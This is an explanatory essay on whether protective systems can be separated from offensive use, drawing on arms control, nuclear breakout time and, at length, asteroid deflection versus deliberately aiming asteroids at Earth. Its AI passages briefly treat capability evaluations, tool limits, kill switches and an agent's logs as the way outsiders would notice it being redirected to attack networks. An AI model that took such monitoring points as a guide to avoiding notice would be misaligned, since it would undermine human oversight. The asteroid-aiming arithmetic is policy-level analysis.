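# Dual-use infrastructure: can systems that monitor and shut down threats be separated from offensive capability?

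## What dual use means for systems built to detect and stop threats

A rocket that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless asteroid onto one. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) thought that steering an asteroid into Earth would be harder than deflecting one, though not by orders of magnitude.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both a civil or protective purpose and an attack. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree, and they ask how the overlap varies from one technology to the next. The same question arises for protective systems, which often share parts, knowledge and operators with weapons or offensive cyber tools. A protective system here means any system built to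 detect, track, control or stop a threat, and how far its protection can be separated from offensive capability depends first on which of these jobs it does.

### Four functions

Detection establishes that a threat exists, and tracking follows it over time. Control keeps something dangerous within limits before it does harm. Intervention means acting on a threat to stop it.

Planetary defence, nuclear policy and artificial intelligence all have examples of each, but the AI examples require some specialist terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, usually a very large neural network that a company has trained on text, code and images. By itself, it responds to prompts. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it take actions over many steps. Nobody can predict everything a model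 will be able to do from its training process alone, so developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what it can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

| Function | Space | Nuclear policy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A telescope survey finds asteroids that cross Earth's orbit | A worldwide monitoring network picks up a nuclear test | A capability evaluation shows that a model can break into networks |
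| Tracking | Astronomers refine an asteroid's orbit over the years | Inspectors keep count of a country's enriched uranium | Location verification checks where an AI chip is, for example from the travel time of signals |
| Control | The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit | An agreement caps the number of machines that enrich uranium | A developer limits the tools that an agent can use |
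| Intervention | A spacecraft changes an asteroid's course | An air strike destroys an enrichment plant | An operator uses a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a device, model or service, often remotely |

The danger is clearest in the bottom row, because a system that can stop a threat by force can usually use that force against other targets. But the rows above it are not automatically harmless. A tester shows that a model can break into a network by getting it to break into one, normally a mock one, and a record of how the model did it would interest an attacker.

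### Capability, authority and intention

Arguments about dual use often go wrong because the two sides are talking about different things: capability, authority or intention. Capability is what someone could do with a system. Authority is the right to order its use, and legislators who write bills for an AI kill switch either settle who has that right or leave it open. Intention is what whoever holds the system means to do with it.

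Vaynman and Volpe describe how American and Soviet negotiators talked past each other in the late 1970s while discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the forthcoming US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. The Americans refused, saying they would not use the Shuttle against satellites "in any respect". This may well have been true, but it addressed American intentions when the Soviets were worried about the Shuttle's capability, and the Americans struggled to find any provision that would let the Soviets verify the assurance. The Americans, in turn, worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.

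*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jervis (1978), gives a reason to think the Soviet position was reasonable. Even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors, and they may change their own minds as new dangers and opportunities arise. Because hardware outlasts these intentions, a rival who needs years to build a counter to a system has to plan around what it could do in anybody's hands. Authority is somewhat firmer than intention, since rewriting a law or a chain of command takes time and leaves traces, but the government that made the rule can usually undo it.

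### The security dilemma and distinguishability

Jervis calls the resulting trap the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so arms can build up even when no state is an aggressor. This is rarely a problem inside a country, where a householder who puts bars on the windows doesn't threaten the neighbors. It is common between states, and Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies.

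How badly the dilemma bites depends, for Jervis, on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether taking territory is easier than holding it. The other is whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. He combines them into four worlds:

- **Attack has the advantage and the postures look alike.** Jervis calls this world "doubly dangerous". Contented states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 resembled it, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage.
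- **Defence has the advantage and the postures look alike.** New arms add more to their owner's security than they take from anyone else's, so peaceful states can often live with one another. Jervis thinks most of history looked like this.
- **Attack has the advantage but the postures differ.** The dilemma disappears, though aggression may still pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and they get a warning when someone starts buying offensive weapons.
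- **Defence has the advantage and the postures differ.** This world is "doubly stable".

In Jervis's account, a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly eliminates the security dilemma, while an advantage for defence only eases it.

People have long disputed whether anyone can draw that line. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that many cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis mostly sides with Simon. Forts, early-warning systems and even Russia's choice of a different railway gauge keep an enemy out but cannot cross a border.

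Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on the situation as much as on the device, as two of his examples show. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles have to wait for the enemy to come to them. The second example is nuclear deterrence. If each side is safe only because it could destroy the other's cities in retaliation, then a state that learns to shield its own cities is free to attack, and its shield counts as an offensive weapon.

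Aggressors also want defences. Hitler built a line of forts, which gave his neighbours little reassurance. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, corrects Jervis by arguing that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive arms, so buying them reveals little about its motives. He argues that states can safely show they mean no harm only when offensive and defensive arms differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

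Vaynman and Volpe extend the idea of distinguishability from attack and defence to military and civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how separately its civilian and military versions are developed, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. For protective systems, distinguishability means how well an outsider can tell a protective system from an offensive one.

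Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. American analysts could now tell the two apart from a distance, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in that decade's arms talks. Satellite surveillance was also improving, which makes it harder to tell how much the physical differences mattered, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate based on those differences.

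They also studied a wider set of 24 weapon technologies. Agreement is least likely, they argue, when a technology's military and peaceful uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy and armed forces, because inspectors would have to look closely and would learn far too much. They place five cases in this group, including cyber weapons, drones and space systems since 1970, and find only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. Five cases that they coded themselves are weak evidence for a general rule, and for one of the five, motor vehicles, they record no agreement even being considered. They predict that AI, which is not among the 24 technologies, will join this group because they think military AI systems will look much like peaceful ones.

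### Three kinds of separation

An engineer, a diplomat and a lawyer would each try to pull protection and attack apart in a different way.

Technical separation means designing the protective system so that it cannot attack without added parts or work. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted a crude version of this, in which merchant ships would carry guns only at the stern so that they could fire on a pursuer but not start a fight. Informational separation means designing monitoring so that it reveals only the answer to one agreed question. Institutional separation means using rules and custody to stop the holder of a dual-use system from attacking with it.

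A plant that enriches uranium for power stations shows how a system can have one kind of separation without the others. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent of it and a weapon needs about 90 per cent, but the same plant can produce either, so it lacks technical separation. Suppose the plant's government joins the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons but allows enrichment, and lets in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The plant now has institutional separation, because the government has promised not to acquire weapons and outsiders would report a breach, but its machines are unchanged. It also lacks informational separation, since inspectors notice much besides the uranium. In 1967, West German officials complained that the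 Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage.

Suppose instead that a sealed instrument reported only whether any uranium in the plant exceeded an agreed level of enrichment. That would be informational separation, but without a treaty the owner could still make bomb fuel at any time. A telescope that surveys asteroids has technical separation about as strong as possible, because it cannot move anything. It lacks informational separation, because its published catalogue of orbits also identifies candidates for anyone who wants to aim an asteroid.

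### Breakout time

Few designs make it impossible to use a protective or civil system for attack, but most add work, and it is useful to estimate how much. Breakout time is the time between a decision to use such a system for attack and the system being ready. Estimating it requires working out what steps remain, how long they take and whether others would see them.

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear policy, where analysts use it more narrowly. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines it as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, conventionally 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The uranium would still be a gas at that point, and Iran would have to turn it into powder, make a metal core from the powder, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile.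 A leaked threat assessment that Israel's defence minister received in June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to have a bomb. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association during the negotiations with Iran, wanted officials to consider an "effective breakout" as well, because the narrow measure leaves out some of the steps to a weapon.

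Even the narrow measure, Iran's breakout time, changed greatly within a decade. Estimates were two to three months before an interim deal in 2013, about 12 months under the full agreement of 2015, and three to six months in June 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the agreement's limits. Two years later, Albright and Burkhard (2022) judged in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* that Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent to be sure of making a nuclear explosive.

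The separation between civil and military enrichment shrinks as a country stockpiles enriched uranium. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are not. Reaching 20 per cent uranium-235 means removing roughly 965 of the unwanted atoms, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing only about 27 more. The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the effort of making weapons-grade material. A country can therefore do most of the work in the open, for a purpose it can call civil. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran still held 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to an Economic Times headline that the Arms Control Association lists among its press coverage.

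How soon outsiders notice a breakout matters as much as how long it takes. Their time to respond is the breakout time minus the time they take to notice. They have about a month if they discover a 12-month breakout in the eleventh month, but nearly twelve weeks if they discover a three-month breakout in the first week. In the Iranian case, inspectors monitored enrichment, but the later steps take place in workshops and are easier to hide.

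Breakout time measures capability, "not intent", according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's breakout time fell by more than half between 2019 and mid-2020, yet the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. A short breakout time is a reason to watch a country closely, but it does not by itself show that the country is about to attack.

The measure also applies to systems unrelated to uranium, where it can be very short. For a spacecraft that docks with satellites, it may be the length of one manoeuvre. An AI agent that searches its owner's network for flaws so that the owner can repair them may need only a different instruction and a connection to the target to search someone else's network. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice the change unless they could read the agent's logs.

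## Deflecting asteroids and aiming them

An asteroid would be a slow weapon, because an attacker would have to launch a spacecraft, wait months or years for it to reach the asteroid, push the asteroid off course, and then wait for it to reach Earth. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, knew this when they wrote in the summer of 1994, but they still wanted the world to put off building any means of deflection. They were troubled by the enthusiasm of the weapons laboratories, whose budgets were falling after the Cold War. Los Alamos had held a three-day workshop on intercepting asteroids and comets, and they complained that it included no clear statement that the technology itself might be dangerous.

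### The case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid would have to be about 1.5 kilometres across to cause a global catastrophe. An asteroid of that size would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people, most of them through starvation or disease. Sagan and Ostro expected such an impact once in a few hundred thousand years, or a chance of one in a few thousand per century.

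They also expected a long warning. A team under the NASA astronomer David Morrison had proposed Spaceguard, a survey in which six telescopes around the world would find more than 95 per cent of the threatening asteroids at least a kilometre across. It would take 30 years and cost $300 million. Because astronomers can project an asteroid's orbit far ahead, the survey would probably reveal a collision many decades or even centuries before it happened. Governments could wait for such a warning before building the means of deflection. Building it later would probably be cheaper and safer, and governments would lose "almost nothing" by the delay.

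An attacker trying to steer an asteroid into Earth could use only one that already passes fairly close. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids around a kilometre across, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one a century would come within an attacker's reach. With two colleagues, they calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect the best candidate, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. That is little more than the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, and a kilometre-sized asteroid would hit with hundreds of times as much energy.

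They thought about 2,000 such asteroids existed. If 100 asteroids offer one opportunity a century, 2,000 offer one every five years, so they believed that an attacker with a nearly complete catalogue might need only a few years to choose an asteroid and redirect it into the Earth.

As an example of someone who would do it, they cited Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany itself in early 1945. The threat of retaliation would probably not have deterred him. They could not think of a reliable safeguard. They considered spreading the technology among many nations, so that each could undo another's misuse, or reserving it for the United Nations, but called both ideas "wildly unrealistic at present".

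Their conclusion rests on comparing the natural risk, one in a few thousand per century, with the risk of misuse. They never estimated the risk of misuse, describing it only as "unknown but probably much higher".

Sagan and Ostro admitted that the survey would help such an attacker, but they supported it because nobody can safely wait without one. They worried more about the public's reaction. Astronomers would report thousands of asteroids passing closer than the Moon before finding one about to hit, and frightened voters might demand a defence against threats that did not exist.

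Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, also backed the survey, but he wanted to develop and test nuclear defences without waiting for it to find a threat. He and Sagan had fallen out in the 1980s over missile defence and nuclear winter. Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that when the organiser of a 1993 conference on asteroid impacts invited them both, Teller refused to meet Sagan or write a joint paper with him.

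### How hard each side must push

A small push to an asteroid grows with time because it changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun. Suppose a spacecraft speeds one up slightly in its direction of travel. The asteroid swings out to a larger orbit, takes longer over each circuit and arrives late. On a circular orbit, a change of speed Δv that is some fraction of the orbital speed v enlarges the orbit by twice that fraction. By Kepler's third law the period then grows by three times the fraction, or 3Δv/v, and the asteroid falls behind by that share of every circuit. In a lead time T it would have covered a distance vT, so at the end it is out of place by

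displacement ≈ (3Δv/v) × vT = 3 × Δv × T

*Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* (2021) and *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (2017) both use the general relation behind this formula, in which the displacement equals the distance the asteroid covers multiplied by the fractional change in its period. Only the factor of three depends on the orbit being circular.

Ten years is about 316 million seconds. An astronomical unit, the average distance from Earth to the Sun, is about 150 million kilometres.

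| Task, with ten years' lead | Displacement | Change of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the point of impact by 1,000 km | 1,000 km | 0.1 cm/s |
| Turn away an asteroid heading for Earth's centre | 6,400 km (Earth's radius) | 0.7 cm/s |
| Bring in one that would miss by the distance of the Moon | 384,000 km | 41 cm/s |
| Bring in one that would miss by 0.01 astronomical units | 1.5 million km | 1.6 m/s |

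A defender has to change the asteroid's arrival time by about three and a half minutes, while an attacker using an asteroid that would otherwise miss Earth by 0.01 astronomical units has to change it by about 14 hours. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) says Earth takes eight minutes to move by its own radius, but that is closer to the time it takes to move by its diameter.

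To hit Earth with an asteroid that would otherwise miss by 0.01 astronomical units (1.5 million kilometres), an attacker needs about 235 times as large a push as a defender does. The push must also be accurate to within about 0.4 per cent, because an error of more than Earth's radius over that distance makes the asteroid miss. A defender who pushes twice as hard as necessary only wastes fuel, unless the extra push sets up a later collision.

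Sagan and Ostro's claim that aiming is not harder by orders of magnitude therefore looks too strong. The ratio of the attacker's push to the defender's equals the asteroid's original miss distance in Earth radii, so it stays below ten only for asteroids that would pass within about 64,000 kilometres. If a catastrophic impact happens every 500,000 years, an asteroid large enough to cause one passes that close only about once in 5,000 years. But Sagan and Ostro's argument can still hold, because nuclear explosives can supply more than enough energy. They expected even a defender to use several to many explosions of up to 20 megatons each, and 60 megatons for 1991 OA falls within that range.

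The attacker would also have to push the asteroid more than once. Sagan and Ostro estimated that a single blow that changed a kilometre-sized asteroid's speed by more than about 1 metre per second would break it up, because its gravity is so weak. They advised defenders to "herd" an asteroid with a series of smaller explosions, tracking it after each one, and the attacker could do the same.

### What the formula leaves out

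The formula describes only timing. An asteroid hits if its orbit crosses Earth's and both bodies reach the crossing together, and an earlier push changes the asteroid's arrival time more. Pushing early helps much less if the asteroid's orbit passes 0.01 astronomical units outside or above Earth's, because changes to the orbit's shape do not build up from one circuit to the next. On an orbit like Earth's, closing that gap would take a push of roughly 75 to 300 metres per second, however early it came. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) makes the related point that the change in the minimum distance between the two orbits can differ significantly from the displacement of the asteroid. Attackers who rely on a small, early push can therefore choose only among asteroids whose orbits already almost touch Earth's.

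Some of the formula's other omissions change the numbers less. Only the part of the displacement that runs across the asteroid's path towards Earth helps it to miss, so the defender's result depends on the angle at which the orbits cross. Earth's gravity also pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. This makes Earth about 15 per cent wider as a target for an asteroid approaching at 20 kilometres per second, and the effect is larger for slower ones. On an elongated orbit, a push near the Sun achieves more than the formula predicts. With only weeks or months to go, the effect of the changed orbital period has no time to build up, so the displacement is closer to Δv × T.

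A much smaller push can be enough if it comes before a close pass by Earth, because Earth's gravity bends the asteroid's path and turns a tiny difference before the pass into a huge one afterwards. An asteroid that flies through a small region of space called a keyhole will return and hit Earth, so preventing the collision only requires nudging the asteroid out of the keyhole. *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 paper on deflection methods, gives figures for Apophis, an asteroid that will pass Earth in 2029 and that astronomers then thought might return to hit it. Deflecting Apophis after the 2029 pass would take a change in speed of about 5 centimetres per second, but deflecting it beforehand could take as little as 0.0005 millimetres per second.

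This factor of 100,000 applies to accidental deflections as well as deliberate ones. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, warn that a spacecraft that accidentally hit an asteroid with many keyholes could create a future impact emergency. A deliberate attacker could easily push the asteroid hard enough but would struggle to aim it, because a keyhole is a far smaller target than Earth.

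### Why an asteroid would make a poor weapon

Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) give the fullest military assessment in an appendix to *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. They concluded that asteroid weapons would probably remain "safely in the realm of science fiction". Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for philanthropists who want to reduce catastrophic risks, reaches the same conclusion and adds further objections.

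One argument is that deflection does not require the ability to aim. Founders Pledge notes that everywhere else is a far bigger target than Earth. The worked example supports this, but the accuracy an attacker needs depends on what they want to hit. RAND estimated that a 1 per cent error in the push could move the impact by about 1,000 kilometres, so an attack on a particular large target would need accuracy of one part in 10,000. An attacker who wants a global catastrophe only has to hit Earth somewhere, and in the example the asteroid still does so with an error of 0.7 centimetres per second. According to RAND, NASA's network of tracking antennas can measure the speed of a distant probe to about 0.1 millimetres per second. An attacker who left a radio beacon on the asteroid could use similar methods to detect and correct an error.

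Asteroids would also be slow weapons. RAND estimated that an attack would take months at best, which might give an enemy time to force the attacker to give up. Founders Pledge adds that the political situation may have changed completely by the time the asteroid arrives. RAND studied only smaller asteroids that could replace a nuclear arsenal, because nobody would believe a threat to cause mass extinction with one more than a kilometre across. These are good reasons for a government that wants territory or concessions to choose another weapon.

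They do not apply to somebody who wants mass death, the case that worried Sagan and Ostro. Founders Pledge answers that even an actor close to wanting everyone dead has cheaper options, such as engineered diseases. RAND makes a similar comparison for states. It estimated that developing the atomic bomb cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars and that an asteroid weapon would cost at least ten times as much.

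RAND's estimate covers an attacker who starts from nothing and does not use nuclear explosives. It assumes a solar-powered machine that would dig up material from the asteroid and throw it into space at 1 kilometre per second. Moving even a small iron asteroid with less than a month to go would require throwing off tens of tonnes in tens of thousands of shots, and an error in one shot could spoil the aim. No terrorist group is likely to try this. A ruler who took over a finished planetary defence system would spend much less, because somebody else would already have paid for the rockets and explosives. Building a defence therefore weakens an otherwise strong cost objection, which supports Sagan and Ostro's advice.

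Sagan and Ostro doubted the next objection, that everybody would see the attack coming. They asked whether anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and whether an attacker could hide them behind the asteroid. RAND thought a large programme would be hard to conceal, except perhaps inside "a larger, nominally civil, program" such as space-based solar power.

But the asteroid's changed position would still reveal the attack. A year after a push of 1.6 metres per second, the asteroid would be about 150,000 kilometres from its predicted position, and any astronomer who looked for it there would notice that it was missing. The catalogue that helps an attacker choose an asteroid also helps others detect that somebody has moved it. Detection requires telescopes to observe the asteroid again, which can take years if it stays near the Sun in the sky.

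Founders Pledge also argues that defenders could deflect the asteroid again. If an attack began ten years before impact and defenders responded soon after, they would need to change the asteroid's speed by only about 0.7 centimetres per second. With one year left they would need a change of 7 centimetres per second, and with one month left, more than 2 metres per second. An attacker could leave them less time by waiting until a year before impact, but would then have to change the asteroid's speed by 16 metres per second, in many separate pushes.

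Defenders can only do this if they have a deflection system to launch, and Sagan and Ostro did not want anyone to build one yet. Ten years might be long enough to build one in a hurry, but one year probably would not be. The objection is therefore most convincing if several countries have deflection systems, which Sagan and Ostro considered and rejected as unrealistic.

Together, these objections make a deliberate attack look very unlikely in the coming decades. Sagan and Ostro gave no evidence that misuse was more probable than a natural impact, and the worked example shows that misuse would be harder than they suggested. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may rise if people settle other planets. A settlement on Mars could bombard Earth without harming its own climate, and it would have better access to the asteroid belt. But Founders Pledge expects that even then, warring settlements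 would have better weapons than asteroids.

### An asteroid that is already coming

Aiming an asteroid becomes easy if it is already on course to hit Earth. Suppose astronomers find one that will hit a particular country in ten years. As a spacecraft slowly pushes it away, the predicted point of impact moves across Earth's surface until the asteroid is on course to miss. Morrison describes how this point might start in country A and cross countries B, C and D, which were not originally in danger. If the spacecraft fails halfway, the asteroid hits country C instead.

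The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart called this the "real" deflection dilemma because it arises whatever method the defender uses. In *The Worst Case* (2022), the philosopher Joel Marks imagines an American mission that drags the impact point across Moscow, leading the Russian government to threaten retaliation or strike first.

Whoever controls such a mission could also deliberately stop it halfway and call the resulting impact an accident. Moving the impact point by 1,000 kilometres takes a velocity change of only 0.1 centimetres per second, less than a full deflection requires. The opportunity is rare because it requires an asteroid already heading for Earth. But a government would have a legitimate reason to launch the mission, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from an attack until the push ended early. Publishing flight plans would help, and Founders Pledge suggests that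 countries share the exact path of any deflection.

### Explosives, impactors and gravity tractors

Engineers have proposed several ways to move asteroids, and some would be more useful to an attacker than others.

Nuclear explosives are the most powerful of the three methods. In the usual plan, a device explodes above the surface and the blast pushes the asteroid away. In a 2015 article that Transcend republished, the risk analyst Seth Baum cites a study that rated this method 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear alternatives it examined. Of the three methods, only nuclear explosives could plausibly bring in a kilometre-sized asteroid from 0.01 astronomical units within ten years. They are imprecise, because nobody knows exactly how strongly an asteroid holds together or how it will react, so an attacker would need repeated explosions and careful tracking. They also have a much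 more obvious offensive use, since an explosive built for asteroids can destroy a city directly, without years of waiting.

A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that crashes into its target. NASA tested one in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across that orbits the larger asteroid Didymos. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that the crash changed the orbital period by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. Before the crash, Dimorphos took just under 12 hours to complete an orbit, moving at about 17 centimetres per second. By the relation in the worked example, a 33-minute change in period corresponds to a change in speed of about 2.7 millimetres per second.

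A push equal to DART's would take about 25 years to shift an Earth-bound asteroid the size of Dimorphos, DART's target, by Earth's radius. A kilometre-sized asteroid has around 250 times the mass. Steering one into Earth when it would otherwise miss by 0.01 astronomical units would take more than 100,000 crashes as strong as DART's, spread across its surface and all made ten years before it reached Earth.

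Larger impactors would still move an asteroid only a short distance relative to Earth's size. *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) simulates a spacecraft that stays attached to the last stage of its rocket to hit harder. With ten years' lead, it would displace the asteroid in the simulation by about 400 kilometres, a sixteenth of Earth's radius. An ordinary impactor would displace it by about 225 kilometres in 25 years.

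Impactors come close to technical separation when the asteroid is large. They can help a defender who has decades of warning or a keyhole to exploit, but an attacker would need thousands more of them. The separation is weaker for small asteroids. A crash like DART's would change the speed of a 50-metre asteroid by about 9 centimetres per second, enough over ten years to make one that would have missed Earth by 80,000 kilometres hit it. An asteroid of roughly that size flattened a large area of forest at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908. Hitting a chosen city would be very difficult, because debris thrown out by the crash adds to the push by an amount that is hard to predict.

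Gravity tractors are weaker but more precise. A tractor is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid for months or years, slowly pulling it along by gravity. *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons*, in Scientific American, recommends combining the two non-nuclear methods. An impactor would deliver the main push, and a tractor would monitor the result and make a small correction if the asteroid was heading for a keyhole.

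An attacker could not use a tractor to bring in a large asteroid, but might use one as a defender would, to correct the aim after a stronger push. A tractor could also be enough to shift the impact point of a small asteroid already on course to hit Earth. It is therefore the least dangerous of these methods in most cases, but one of the more useful for the halfway attack.

Even slower methods offer an attacker almost nothing. *Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* proposes changing an asteroid's colour so that sunlight gradually alters its orbit. This would displace a 50-metre asteroid by about 3,000 kilometres in a century. Few governments would worry about a weapon that took several generations to work, but such a slow method is also of little use against an asteroid that astronomers find late.

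### Nuclear explosives on standby

Most of the danger from nuclear planetary defence probably comes from the explosives themselves, on Earth. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, asks whether a deflection programme would prevent more harm from asteroids than it would cause through war. He assumes governments would also have non-nuclear methods, so nuclear explosives would be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are rare but very severe.

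The other half of the calculation is much less certain. A nuclear deflection programme might slow disarmament by giving governments a respectable reason to keep their weapons. Whether this would make the world more dangerous has long been disputed, because nuclear weapons make major wars more destructive but may also deter countries from starting them. Baum reached no firm conclusion about the overall risk. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, he says with low confidence that nuclear deflection would tend to increase it.

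Asteroid defense already shows some sign of affecting disarmament. A 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited in Baum's 2015 article, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, was keeping some surplus warhead parts for possible use against asteroids.

Detecting asteroids can reduce the risk of war. An asteroid that explodes in the atmosphere resembles a nuclear blast, and *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions* warns that officials might mistake one for an attack. It recommends better knowledge of nearby asteroids and better communication between astronomers and the military. Sagan and Ostro did not mention this benefit in their 1994 case for asteroid surveys.

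Space law restricts nuclear explosives more than other deflection methods. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to explode nuclear devices in space, so a member that launched a bomb from the ground and exploded it beside an asteroid would break the treaty, even to prevent an impact. Keeping nuclear bombs in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty. Sagan and Ostro assumed that governments would relax these rules in a real emergency.

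Neither treaty bans impactors or tractors. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids members to use the manipulation of natural processes as a weapon, on Earth or in space. This arguably covers aimed asteroids, but it does not stop anyone from owning the equipment. The law therefore provides only institutional separation for the non-nuclear methods, through a promise about how they will be used.

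### Comets that leave no time to build

Sagan and Ostro's advice works only if astronomers find the threat early, and both men admitted that astronomers might get only a few months' warning of a long-period comet. Such comets come from far beyond the outermost planet, and their gas and dust make their paths hard to predict. Sagan and Ostro thought these comets might account for up to a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They accepted this risk because they believed an adequate defence was too expensive and would create even less acceptable risks.

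Marks thinks this is a reckless gamble. An object the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, about 10 kilometres across, would not be visible until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It might then reach Earth in less than a year, and building and launching a mission would take far longer. Nuclear explosives are the only mature technology that could stop it, so he wants governments to keep them ready to launch or already in position. He also doubts that waiting will produce a safer method, since anything powerful enough to stop such an object would be dangerous too.

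The orbital arithmetic supports him on the need to act quickly. A spacecraft that met the comet two months before impact would have to change the comet's speed by about 1.2 metres per second, about 180 times the change needed with ten years' lead. A 10-kilometre comet also has around a thousand times the volume of a kilometre-sized asteroid. Marks cites calculations by Lubin and Cohen suggesting that existing nuclear technology could cope with an object of this size at short notice if governments prepared in advance.

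The value of preparing depends on how often such comets hit. Morrison's 2005 estimate of their share of the risk is much lower than Sagan and Ostro's. He writes that asteroids account for at least 99 per cent of the risk in the sizes that matter most, although comets may be a substantial part of the danger from objects of 10 kilometres or more. He estimates that mass extinctions from impacts occur tens to hundreds of millions of years apart, which implies a chance per century of roughly one in a hundred thousand to one in several million for asteroids and comets together.

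Marks replies that even an improbable threat of extinction deserves urgency, because risk is probability multiplied by harm. He is right, but the same rule applies to the defence, so a standing force of nuclear explosives is worth having only if it prevents more expected harm than it adds through war, accident or theft. A nuclear war would be less likely to kill everyone than the impact of a 10-kilometre comet, so a small increase in the chance of war might be tolerable. But no one has shown that the increase would be small enough, and Baum's analysis suggests that this would be difficult to show.

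How much offensive capability a stock of nuclear explosives for deflection adds also depends on how many nuclear weapons already exist. A few more would change little today. In a disarmed world they would be the only ones left, and the danger would depend mainly on who had custody of them. The defence works against comets only if the explosives are kept ready, but this also gives whoever controls them a breakout time close to zero, at least for an attack on Earth.

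### Where practice stands in 2026

Governments have partly followed Sagan and Ostro's advice, and the surveys went ahead. Morrison reported in 2005 that astronomers had found about 60 per cent of an estimated 1,100 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and that none of these threatened an impact in the next several centuries. Each discovery of a harmless large asteroid has lowered the natural risk, which strengthens the case for waiting, but it has also given a potential attacker more asteroids to choose from. By Sagan and Ostro's ratio, 1,100 known asteroids would offer an opportunity about every nine years. Most smaller objects remain unknown. Marks put the number of objects of Tunguska size or larger at more than a million, of which astronomers were tracking about 25,000 in 2021.

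NASA's stated strategy in 2021 was also close to the 1994 advice. Lindley Johnson, then its Planetary Defense Officer, told Marks that the aim was to find any hazardous object early enough to deal with it "by whatever means space technology at that time allows". DART went further by testing a deflection method before anyone had found a threat, but it used an impactor, which is of little use for aiming large asteroids. A draft decision guide from the Outer Space Institute (2023) sets out the same preference. Its ideal response is early detection, broad international cooperation, reconnaissance and a non-nuclear deflection with backups, and it treats everything else as second best.

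No one has tested nuclear deflection on a real asteroid. Palmer (2025) reports that such a test may never happen, partly because a failed launch could spread radioactive material through the atmosphere. In February 2026, Physics World's *Asteroid deflection* called DART a first step and said much more work was needed. It featured Rahil Makadia, an aerospace engineer who studies how to get a deflection right the first time.

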